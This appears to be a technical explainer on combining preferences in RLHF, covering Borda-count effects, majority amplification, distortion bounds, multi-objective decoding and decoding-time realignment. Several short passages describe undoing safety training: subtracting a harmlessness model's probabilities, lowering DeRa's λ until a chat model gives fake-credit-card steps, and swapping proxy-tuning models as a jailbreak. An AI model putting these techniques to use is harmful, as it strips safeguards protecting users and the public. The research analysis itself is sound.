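The fit therefore matches each response's total wins, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. If we also count half a win for each response against itself, the predicted total is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so the response with the most wins gets the highest reward. Ranking responses by total wins is called the Borda count, and this argument is the core of Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem. The argument assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a reward function that can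 take any shape.

The Borda count can conflict with the majority's preference as well as with the average. Suppose 60% of the students have low incomes, there are now three responses, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer.

| Response | Low-income (60%) | Others (40%) | Average | Total wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explains the Pell Grant | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
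| B: lists scholarships | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C: describes loans | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

On every pair, the majority chooses the response with the higher average reward. The fit still puts B first, and predicts that 58% of students prefer B to A when 60% prefer A. B comes first because it always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time. Without C in the data, A would come first. So which of two responses gets the higher reward can depend on what else the annotators compared.

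Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is the average of a response's percentile in each person's own ranking, so it doesn't reflect how strongly anyone feels. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average opinion when opinions about every response vary around its mean in the same way and independently of each other, except under certain unusual distributions. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about loans.

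Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. For example, if the low-income students' reward for A were 1.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but B would have the highest average.

The same problem arises when a single annotator judges different objectives at different times. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. They then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, so that disagreement would widen the range. Ranking responses by the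 bottom 1% of that range cut the rate to 13% in the best version. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model trained on both kinds of data.

### How training amplifies a majority

Even if the fitted reward is acceptable, the policy trained on it won't give responses in proportion to their support. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work this out for two responses. Suppose that a share p of comparisons favours y over y′. The Bradley–Terry fit sets the reward gap to log(p/(1 − p)), and putting this into the closed formula for the best policy gives

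π⋆(y) / π⋆(y′) = [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Training therefore raises the population shares to the power 1/β. With a 60/40 split and β = 0.1, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5^10, or about 58. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the trained policy gives the majority response 98% of the time. The two would be equally likely only if the reference favoured the minority response by about 58 to 1.

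| Share of comparisons won | Probability at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues say β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. They also extend the result to many responses, with p as the share of people who like a response best. That version assumes that one set of rewards can reproduce all the choices, as the *Plackett–Luce model* (an extension of Bradley–Terry to whole rankings) requires. It fails in the three-response example, where 60% of people like A best but B gets the highest reward.

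The formula depends only on how often each answer is chosen. A 60/40 split could mean that everyone slightly prefers y and chooses it 60% of the time. Each person's own best policy at β = 0.1 would then also give y 98% of the time, so nobody loses from pooling. But if 60% of people always want y and 40% always want y′, the second group almost never gets the answer it wants.

Slocum and colleagues propose *Soft Preference Learning* as a remedy. The KL penalty is the difference between two terms, the *cross-entropy*, which is high when the policy gives responses that are unlikely under the reference, and the policy's own *entropy*, which is high when its responses vary. Ordinary RLHF gives both terms the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy a separate weight, α:

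average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

For two responses, the best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). With α = 1 and an even reference, a 60/40 split in preferences leads the policy to produce the two responses in the same 60/40 proportion. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, it produces the majority response 88% of the time. The change is equivalent to raising the temperature of the finished DPO policy over whole responses. The usual temperature setting instead flattens each token's distribution separately, which soon produces nonsense.

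Slocum and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. They paired three measures of quality with three of variety, and on all nine pairs Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature. On the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved in 128, but DPO did better on the easy and medium problems. Soft Preference Learning also made the models' confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate. Because quality fell as α rose, the best results in practice came from values of α between β and 1, not from full proportionality.

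### How large are the proved losses?

*MaxMin-RLHF* contains an "impossibility result" for training on a single pooled reward. It assumes Bradley–Terry choices and rewards that depend on a list of features of each response. For a group that makes up a share η of the population, the shortfall from the best policy for that group is at least

λ × ε × (1 − η) / (64 β² L D²)

Here ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are, D is a limit on the size of the features, and λ and L are other constants of the problem. The bound grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual.

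As printed, however, the bound can't hold for groups that differ only slightly. As with similar weightings, halving a small difference between groups cuts the exact loss to about a quarter. The printed bound would only halve, so it would eventually exceed the loss. Because its constants are unknown, the bound also gives no general idea of how large the loss is. We can calculate the loss directly in the earlier case, where 80% prefer one response by 2 and 20% prefer the other by 2. With β = 1, each member of the majority loses 0.09 under the pooled policy, and each member of the minority loses 1.00.

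Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove explicit numerical bounds on *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(κ × (utility of x − utility of y)), and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. A larger κ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The paper writes β for κ, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

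If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible responses. The proof uses a population whose choices reveal nothing. Take κ = 10, and suppose that 4.8% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 95.2% give the special response 0 and everything else 0.01. The few who care a lot and the many who care a little cancel out, so every pair splits 50/50. No method can then find the special response except by luck, although its average utility of 0.048 is five times that of any other.

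If each person makes several comparisons, the bound still applies to RLHF and to any other method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every alternative. The table compares the bound with the most that RLHF can lose when nothing keeps the policy close to the reference.

| κ | How often people choose the best possible response over the worst | Distortion no method can rule out | Upper limit for RLHF |
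|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that when κ is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ, twice the general minimum. DPO has the same distortion in their setting because the policy can take any form.

A constraint on the distance from the reference can make RLHF much worse, with distortion growing exponentially in κ. To follow Gölz and colleagues' construction with κ = 10, suppose one person in 5,000 gives responses A, B and C utilities of 0, 1 and 0, and everyone else gives them 0.1, 0 and 1. If C appears in the comparisons at least 25,000 times as often as A or B, the fitted rewards for A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but B wins slightly more often because of the few people who prefer it, so it gets a higher reward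 than A. If the reference almost never gives C, the constraint prevents RLHF from choosing C, and it chooses B over A even though B's average utility is 500 times lower. This construction requires the compared responses to be distributed very differently from the reference policy's own, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two distributions match.

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the allowed distance of the reference, including the one with the highest average utility. Because σ lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, Gölz and colleagues turn this win rate into an inequality between average utilities. That inequality gives exactly the minimum distortion in the table. Their proof holds for any reference policy and any convex constraint,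 including one on the chi-squared divergence.

These ratios can make small losses look large. In the 50/50 example, a distortion of 5 corresponds to a regret of less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to every utility would reduce the ratio to 1.04 without changing the regret or anyone's choices.

### Evidence from annotators

Real annotators often disagree, but few datasets let researchers find out why. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts each judged on a five-point scale. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of them. The study couldn't use PRISM, another well-known dataset, because no two PRISM annotators rate the same item. According to *MixDPO* (2026), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data came from about 115 people, but the published version doesn't identify who made each comparison.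 Researchers therefore can't trace disagreements in that data to particular groups.

Two preliminary papers describe attempts to model annotators separately. *PEBS* (2026), a workshop paper, points out that people use a 0–100 rating scale in different ways, so a model fitted to pooled ratings matches no individual. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) divided 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The group models were 53.2% and 52.7% accurate, compared with 52.1% for the pooled model. All three were barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much separate models could help.

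It may be better to record how long people take to choose as well as what they choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, rely on people's tendency to choose faster when they feel strongly. In their model, evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold. If response times are ignored, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that choices and times together identify the average utility gap, even if each anonymous person chooses only once. In the grant example, the low-income students' quick decisions would show how much they cared.

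The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between rewards at different times, and it removed the error that remained when they used choices alone. Standard language-model datasets don't record response times. Even if they did, the time spent reading two long answers would presumably make the signal harder to extract.

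### When is a pooled answer defensible?

When one policy has to serve everyone, any choice favours some people over others, and there are reasonable arguments for several rules.

Following the majority is often best on average. If 60% of people want one answer, 40% want another and all care equally, always giving the majority's answer satisfies 60% of requests. Answering in proportion to support satisfies only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The amplified policy, which gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, satisfies nearly 60%. Amplification nearly eliminates the minority's representation here, but it does not reduce average satisfaction. It can also remove noise. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of Anthropic's comparisons and that much of this is probably random error, which a majority vote would correct.

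Average utility is the natural goal when some people care more than others. Arrow's theorem, a result in voting theory, shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of basic conditions. Echenique and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes nobody can compare strength of preference between people, and that averaging becomes possible when such comparisons can be made. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits that influence, though annotators can sometimes gain under it by misreporting their preferences. A developer could also try to protect the worst-off group, which is called *maximin*.

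The case for one policy weakens once the developer knows something relevant about the user. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to policies that depend on a user's groups, which may overlap. Their method gives every group the guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If a group's members share a favourite response, the method's distortion for that group approaches 1, provided the constraint allows the policy to give that response every time. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, knowing them does not improve the worst case.

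Brodkey and colleagues tried the method in an exploratory study of 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, learning from one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.12 for serving the coffees at random and 1.28 for a single policy from ordinary Nash learning. Compared with random serving, the single policy raised average utility across the population but left several groups worse off.

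## How can specialised models be combined for any weighting?

A developer who knows a user's weighting can train a policy for it, but a separate training run for every weighting soon takes a lot of compute. Shi and colleagues instead start from one specialised model per objective and compute the best policy for any weighting from the models' probabilities. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), works because the reward can be recovered from a policy trained to the optimum.

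### Deriving the rule

Suppose specialised model π_i is optimal for reward R_i, and that all the models share the same reference policy, divergence and β. Write u_i(y) for the ratio π_i(y)/π_ref(y). The reverse formula gives each reward up to a constant:

R_i(y) = β f′(u_i(y)) + βZ_i

Adding the rewards with the user's weights gives

r_w(y) = β × [w_1 f′(u_1(y)) + … + w_M f′(u_M(y))] + a constant

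We now have a single reward, so we can apply the closed form again. Dividing by β removes it, and one new normaliser Z absorbs all the constants:

π⋆_w(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( w_1 f′(u_1(y)) + … + w_M f′(u_M(y)) − Z )

The right-hand side contains no rewards and no β. If there are few responses, a computer can find Z by bisection. Shi and colleagues start the search from the smallest and largest values of the weighted sum, each minus f′(1). At the lower end, every response gets at least its reference probability, so the probabilities add up to at least one. At the upper end, they add up to at most one.

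For reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm plus one, so the weighted sum of slopes is the logarithm of a product. Because the weights sum to one, the reference policy cancels as well:

π⋆_w(y) = π_1(y)^w_1 × … × π_M(y)^w_M / (the sum of the same product over all responses)

This is the normalised weighted geometric mean of the specialised models.

In the mortgage example, the thoroughness model gives the full page (A), the single sentence (B) and the short paragraph (C) probabilities of 8/13, 1/13 and 4/13. The brevity model gives them 1/13, 8/13 and 4/13. With equal weights, the normalised geometric mean is 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414, the same policy we computed earlier from the rewards. A user who puts 75% of the weight on thoroughness gets 0.456, 0.161 and 0.383, also without further training.

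Picking one of the two models at random gives the arithmetic mean instead (0.346, 0.346 and 0.308), which makes the compromise, C, the least likely response. The geometric mean favours C because the product of a response's two probabilities is high only if both are reasonably high.

### Other divergences, other means

The same two lists of probabilities would imply different rewards if the models had been trained with another divergence. Under forward KL with β = 1, the thoroughness model's probabilities imply that A's reward exceeds B's by 3.79, compared with 2.08 under reverse KL, and that C's reward is only 0.54 below A's. Each model's probabilities then imply that the other's most likely option is very bad and that C is nearly as good as its own, so the combined policy should lean heavily towards C.

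The table shows the combined policy for equal weights under four divergences. The last column gives the result of leaving out Z and rescaling the scores to sum to one.

| Divergence used in training | Combined score without Z | Exact policy for A, B and C | Z left out, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Geometric mean | 0.293, 0.293, 0.414 | 0.293, 0.293, 0.414 |
| Jensen–Shannon | A mean that also depends on π_ref | 0.254, 0.254, 0.491 | 0.269, 0.269, 0.463 |
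| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | Power mean with exponent −0.5 | 0.242, 0.242, 0.515 | 0.261, 0.261, 0.478 |
| Forward KL | Harmonic mean | 0.178, 0.178, 0.644 | 0.235, 0.235, 0.529 |

To see where the harmonic mean comes from, put the slope −1/u into the rule. The result is

π⋆_w(y) = π_ref(y) / ( Z + w_1 π_ref(y)/π_1(y) + … + w_M π_ref(y)/π_M(y) )

Without Z, π_ref cancels, leaving the harmonic mean of the models' probabilities. For an α-divergence, the same steps give the power mean (w_1 π_1^(−α) + … + w_M π_M^(−α))^(−1/α). This power mean goes from the geometric to the harmonic mean as α goes from 0 to 1.

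A real language model has too many possible responses to compute Z, so Shi and colleagues leave it out. This doesn't change the policy under reverse KL, because Z only rescales the scores, but it does under forward KL. In the mortgage example with β = 1, the resulting forward-KL policy has a regret of 0.034, compared with 0.222 for the reference policy, so the shortcut still achieves about 85% of the possible gain.

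Leaving out Z can also change which response scores highest. Suppose the reference probabilities of three responses are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One specialised model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03, and the other gives them 0.30, 0.67 and 0.03. With equal weights, the exact forward-KL policy gives the first response a probability of 0.477 and the second 0.492. Without Z, the first gets 0.503 and the second 0.461. Shi and colleagues justify leaving out Z with a theorem about a different optimisation problem, so the theorem doesn't rule out this kind of reversal.

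Their published code departs further from the formulas. To avoid numerical problems, it combines models trained with Jensen–Shannon as if they had been trained with reverse KL, on the grounds that the two divergences are similar. In the mortgage example, this gives C a probability of 0.414 instead of 0.491. For α-divergences, the code omits the outer power of 1/α. This doesn't change which candidate scores highest, but sampling from the resulting scores would give a flatter distribution than the formula does.

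### An older name for the geometric mean

Statisticians who combine experts' forecasts call the normalised geometric mean a *logarithmic opinion pool* and the arithmetic mean a *linear pool*. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits the logarithmic pool to Peter Hammond, citing a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek.

The two pools differ most when one expert is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The logarithmic pool is about 0.03 and the linear pool about 0.25. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds, so a move from 0.01 to 0.001 counts for far more than a move from 0.5 to 0.491. When language models are combined with a logarithmic pool, one specialised model can almost eliminate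 a response by giving it a very low probability. That is useful if the model has learned that the response is dangerous, but harmful if it has seen too little text of that kind.

The logarithmic pool is also *externally Bayesian*, which means that updating each expert's forecast on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Training on a reward under a KL penalty has the same form as a Bayesian update, since it multiplies each probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. A developer can therefore add a safety reward once, to the combined model, and get the same policy as adding it to every specialised model before combining them.

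The pool gives different answers if we merge outcomes first. Suppose we merge A and C into one outcome, "longer than B". The two models give this outcome probabilities of 12/13 and 5/13, and pooling these gives B a probability of 0.267. Pooling the three original probabilities gives B 0.293. Merging first doesn't change the linear pool's answer, but it does change this pool's, which causes trouble for language models because a first token's probability is the total probability of all the responses that begin with it.

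### Generating a response

MOD never lists whole responses. It builds one a token at a time, and in Shi and colleagues' general version it uses *beam search*, which keeps the K most promising partial responses at each step:

1. Give the prompt and each partial response to every specialised model, and to the reference model if the divergence requires it.
2. For every possible next token, compute the probability that each model assigns to the whole text up to and including that token.
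3. Put these probabilities into the combination rule without Z to get a score.
4. Keep the K highest-scoring texts, and set aside any that have ended.
5. Repeat until the texts end or reach the length limit, then return the finished text with the highest score.

With reverse KL and K = 1, the text so far contributes the same factor to every candidate, so the program can ignore that factor. It only has to multiply each model's log-probability for the next token by that model's weight, add the results and pick the token with the highest total. Adding weighted *logits* (the raw scores a network produces before the softmax) selects the same token.

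Suppose a response begins "A mortgage is a", and the thoroughness model gives "long-term" a probability of 0.6 and "loan" 0.3. The brevity model gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With equal weights, the geometric means are 0.24 for "long-term" and 0.49 for "loan", so MOD continues with "loan". With weights of 0.8 for thoroughness and 0.2 for brevity, the means are 0.42 and 0.37, so MOD continues with "long-term".

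Under forward KL, the text so far does affect how much each model influences the next choice. The score sums w_i divided by model i's probability for the whole text, so a model that assigns the earlier text 1/100 of the probability another model does has 100 times the influence. The combination then increasingly follows whichever model assigns the response the lowest probability.

The combination rule defines a distribution over responses, but always taking the highest score produces only one response. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MOD doesn't give a policy to sample from, so they couldn't measure its KL divergence from the reference and printed example responses instead. A developer can sample from the combined next-token probabilities to get varied responses. But neither procedure generally reproduces the exact policy over whole responses, because of the difficulty with merged outcomes.

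### Costs and requirements

MOD saves training time but slows generation. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, training a model with PPO took 18 hours on three GPUs, or 54 GPU-hours. At that rate, retraining for every weighting of three objectives in steps of 0.1 would take 66 runs and about 3,560 GPU-hours, while training three specialised models would take 162 GPU-hours. The saving grows with the number of weightings, and users can choose weightings that developers didn't anticipate.

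This flexibility requires a pass through each specialised model for every token, plus one through the reference model if the rule includes it. Three 7-billion-parameter models stored at two bytes per parameter take up about 42 gigabytes, not counting working memory. Developers can reduce this with *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra parameters that store the changes fine-tuning made to a shared base model. Shi and colleagues used these or spread the models over several machines. Adapters save memory, but the network still has to run once per objective.

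The models must share a *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. Otherwise the same position in their output vocabularies stands for different pieces of text. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, so models from the Llama and OLMo families can be combined.

MOD doesn't need the models to have the same size or architecture. Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter DPO models with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned coding from examples. The derivation doesn't quite cover this case, because the models had different starting points. If each model i started from its own reference π_ref,i, the geometric mean of the models is optimal for the weighted reward when the penalty measures distance from the geometric mean of the references. That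 combined reference is reasonable if all the individual references are good general models, but poor otherwise.

We can treat a model trained on example answers as optimal for an implied reward. But its training had no β, so its probabilities only determine that reward divided by an unknown constant. A weight of 0.3 on coding therefore has no fixed meaning, and the developer has to try several values to find a good one.

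### When the penalties differ

Developers often tune β separately for each objective. Suppose model i comes from training with strength β_i, and we want the best policy for strength β. With reverse KL, the recovered reward is β_i log(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant. Adding the weighted rewards and dividing by β gives

π⋆_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − c) × π_1(y)^(w_1 β_1/β) × … × π_M(y)^(w_M β_M/β)

where c is the sum of the exponents w_i β_i/β. Each specialised model gets the exponent w_i β_i/β, and the reference gets whatever is left of one.

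In the mortgage example, suppose training for brevity used β_2 = 0.5 while β_1 stayed at 1. The brevity model is now more extreme, with probabilities of 0.012, 0.790 and 0.198. For equal weights and β = 1, the exponents are 0.5 for the thoroughness model, 0.25 for the brevity model and 0.25 for the reference. The combined probabilities are 0.293, 0.293 and 0.414, as before.

A developer who ignored the difference and used exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 would get 0.150, 0.425 and 0.425. That is the best policy for someone who gives brevity a weight of two thirds, under a penalty of strength 2/3. So the developer must record each β_i to give users the weighting they asked for. The reference drops out of the formula only when β equals the weighted average of the β_i. If β is smaller than that average, the reference gets a negative exponent, and the policy moves further from the reference than a weighted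 average of the models' log-probabilities would.

The same reasoning works when the specialised models use different divergences. We recover each reward using the slope of its model's divergence, add the rewards, and then apply the inverse slope of whichever divergence we choose for the final policy.

The weights can also be negative, which reverses an objective. Shi and colleagues combined a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with weights of 5 and −4. The combined model scored −14.88 on harmlessness, compared with −8.26 for the helpfulness model alone, while the helpfulness score barely changed. Someone who can read the probabilities of a model trained to avoid harm can therefore subtract them to produce harmful output.

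### Realignment and proxy-tuning

If the only models are the reference and one trained policy, the formula for unequal penalties becomes a way to change β after training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this DeRa. To mimic training with strength β/λ, they use

π_ref(y)^(1 − λ) × π(y)^λ, rescaled to sum to one

A λ of 0 gives the reference, a λ of 1 gives the trained policy, and a λ above 1 weakens the penalty below its original strength. For the thoroughness model with β = 1, a λ of 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.485, 0.172 and 0.343, which is exactly the optimum for β = 2. DeRa applies this rule to each token in turn, so it is approximate on a real language model.

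Liu, Guo and colleagues tested DeRa on a T5-Large model that they had trained with β = 0.1 to summarise Reddit posts. They used it to mimic penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained a new model at each strength for comparison. With another language model as the judge, the two approaches generally had similar win rates, even for λ above one. Its results also correctly indicated that a weaker penalty would improve the summaries. In a separate test on rewriting arguments, however, a λ of 5 made the model copy its source and lose coherence. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models by mixing the reference and trained models at each denoising step.

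Lowering λ in DeRa can gradually undo safety training. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the Zephyr-7B chat model warned against it at λ = 1, condemned the crime but then offered a general overview at λ = 1/6, and gave the steps at λ = 0.

*Proxy-tuning* reads the reward from a small model and applies it to a large one. Write M⁻ for a small model before fine-tuning, M⁺ for the same model afterwards, and M for a larger untuned model. The ratio M⁺(y)/M⁻(y) is proportional to exp(R/β) for the small model's implied reward. Using M as the reference, the closed form gives

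M(y) × M⁺(y) / M⁻(y), rescaled to sum to one

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) add the corresponding logits token by token in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. On average, this closed 88% of the gap between that model and its own chat version, but the results varied widely by task. On open-ended instructions, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the chat version's 90.4%. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 32.0%, about half of the way to the chat version's 51.8%. When they steered the 13-billion-parameter model with a small coding model, the combination solved fewer problems on both coding tests than the small model did alone.

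Shi and colleagues derive a version for several objectives by replacing M⁺ with the weighted geometric mean of several small tuned models. The developer then fine-tunes only small models, and the large one runs once per token. They also point out that swapping M⁺ and M⁻ gives a known jailbreaking method, because the swap subtracts the implied reward instead of adding it.

### Training one model towards the same target

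Running several models for every response is wasteful if many users want the same weighting. MODPO, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, trains a single policy towards the same optimum. Shi and colleagues connect the two methods by using the second specialised model to supply the second reward in MODPO's formula for the gap in R_1. If the policy is the geometric mean, its log-ratio to the reference is the weighted sum of the two models' log-ratios, up to a constant. The second model's terms then cancel, and the formula gives the true gap in R_1. The geometric mean therefore predicts people's choices correctly and minimises the MODPO loss, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently flexible model.

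MODPO needs a positive w_1 and a new run for each weighting, but each run takes about as much computation as ordinary DPO. Zhou and colleagues report that it produced a range of models using a third of the computation of multi-objective RLHF. Shi and colleagues say that MODPO applies only to reverse KL, but replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with f′(π/π_ref) would extend it to other barriers, just as f-DPO extends DPO.

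A developer who already has the models can skip the comparisons. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains one model to match the next-token probabilities of DeRa's mixed distribution, so generation no longer takes twice the computation. The same approach would work for a mixture of specialised models. The developer could use MOD to try many weightings without training a model for each, and then train one for each of the few weightings that users choose most often.

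## What has been proved about the combined model?

The combination rule recovers each reward from a specialised model, so any guarantee depends on how accurately those models reflect their rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that the rule is exact in the ideal case, and they bound the loss when training is imperfect. Their theorem about the response the decoder returns is much weaker.

### The exact combination

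Suppose each specialised model is exactly optimal for its own reward, and all the models share the same reference policy, β and barrier function, whose slope is continuous and strictly increasing. Shi and colleagues prove that the combination rule, including the normaliser Z, then gives the best policy for the user's weighted reward under the same penalty. The proof is the derivation already given.

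The combined policy is the only optimal policy for that objective, because a strictly increasing slope makes the penalty strictly convex. Retraining on the weighted reward could therefore at best reproduce it. This holds for every weighting, even if the rewards conflict completely. If all the weights are positive, the combined policy also lies on the Pareto front of the separate regularised objectives, because a policy that improved one of them without worsening any other would have a higher weighted total than the optimum.

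*Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) points out that the guarantee concerns the regularised objective, not the reward alone. In the mortgage example with β = 1, the combined policy for equal weights has an average weighted reward of 1.18. Always giving the short paragraph would raise this to 1.39, so a user who cared only about the reward would prefer that. But that policy would incur a penalty of 1.10 for never giving the other two responses, so it would score only 0.29 on the regularised objective, compared with 1.17 for the combined policy.

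Kurennoy and colleagues also note that the normalised geometric mean of any set of models is the best compromise between them, in the same KL sense as for users who share one policy, however the models were trained. It is guaranteed to be the best compromise between the rewards only if each model is optimal for its reward.

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) gives a matching result for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, a specialised model's distribution is Gaussian, and a weighted product of Gaussians is another Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so the normaliser causes no difficulty. For text, nobody can compute the normaliser, so the exact result doesn't cover the decoder that Shi and colleagues use.

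### The theorem behind the decoder

Their decoder leaves out Z and looks for the response with the highest score,

π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( w_1 f′(u_1(y)) + … + w_M f′(u_M(y)) )

To justify this, Shi and colleagues consider a different problem, which is to find the most likely response under the reference policy among those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. The aim is to keep the reference model's behavior wherever it is good enough. They prove, in what they call their key theorem, that the highest-scoring response solves this problem for a certain threshold.

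The proof uses the winning response's weighted reward as the threshold. The theorem therefore means that no response with a weighted reward at least as high as the winner's is more likely than the winner under the reference model.

The proof starts from the weighted sum of slopes, which equals the weighted reward divided by β, plus a constant. The score is therefore π_ref(y) multiplied by an increasing function of the weighted reward. If another response had at least as much reward as the winner and a higher reference probability, it would have a higher score, which contradicts the winner having the highest.

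This argument works for any positive, increasing function, so many other scoring rules satisfy the theorem too. The theorem holds even if the function is so steep that the reward determines almost everything, or so flat that the reference policy does.

In the headache example with equal weights, responses A, B and C have weighted rewards of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The theorem rules out A, because B has a higher reward and a higher reference probability, but it allows B and C. Under reverse KL with β = 1, the scores of B and C are 2.22 and 2.24, so the decoder returns C. With β = 0.5, they are 16.4 and 10.0, so it returns B. The theorem holds in both cases, with a threshold of 1.5 for C and 2 for B. A user who wanted a reward of at least 1.8 couldn't set that as the threshold, because the threshold is known only after the decoder has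 chosen a response. In the mortgage example, the theorem rules out nothing, because the reference gives every response the same probability.

Because of the same weakness, the theorem can't rule out the earlier forward KL example, where leaving out Z changed the top response. One candidate had the higher reward and the other had the higher reference probability, so choosing either satisfies the theorem.

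The theorem is weak, and it doesn't cover the published code for Jensen–Shannon, which combines the models as if they had been trained with reverse KL. Suppose one model gives response X 4 times its reference probability, another gives it 0.27 times, and both give response Y its reference probability. With equal weights, the code uses the geometric mean of these ratios, which is 1.04 for X and 1 for Y. Under Jensen–Shannon, however, the same ratios imply that Y's weighted reward is higher by 0.19β. If Y is also 2% more likely than X under the reference, the code still prefers X, although Y has both the higher weighted reward and the higher reference probability.

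For reverse KL, we can prove something more useful. The highest-scoring response is the most probable response under the exact optimal policy, and it maximises

r_w(y) + β log π_ref(y)

This specifies how much reward makes up for a lower reference probability, which the key theorem does not. It is also the regularised objective of a policy that always gives y, because that policy's KL divergence from the reference is −log π_ref(y). The decoder's target is therefore the best policy among those that always give the same response to a given prompt.

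Such a policy can still be far from the overall optimum. Its regret is −β log π⋆_w(y), which is small only if the optimal policy nearly always gives y. In the headache example with equal weights and β = 1, the optimal policy gives C 42% of the time, so always giving C has a regret of 0.87, compared with 0.03 for the untrained reference. If y has 200 tokens and the optimal policy gives it an average log-probability of log 0.8 per token, the regret is about 45β. The optimality of the combined policy therefore doesn't carry over to a decoder that always returns the policy's most probable response, though users who ask only once see one response either way and may not miss the variety.

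### Why a barrier is necessary

The exact result assumes a barrier function. Shi and colleagues prove that without one, no method that uses only the reference policy, the specialised models and the weighting can have a general guarantee. Such methods include parameter averaging and multi-objective decoding.

Their illustration uses the generator f = 0, which means no penalty at all. There are four responses and two objectives, and the rewards take one of two forms:

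| Response | First case: R_1, R_2 | Second case: R_1, R_2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| 3 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

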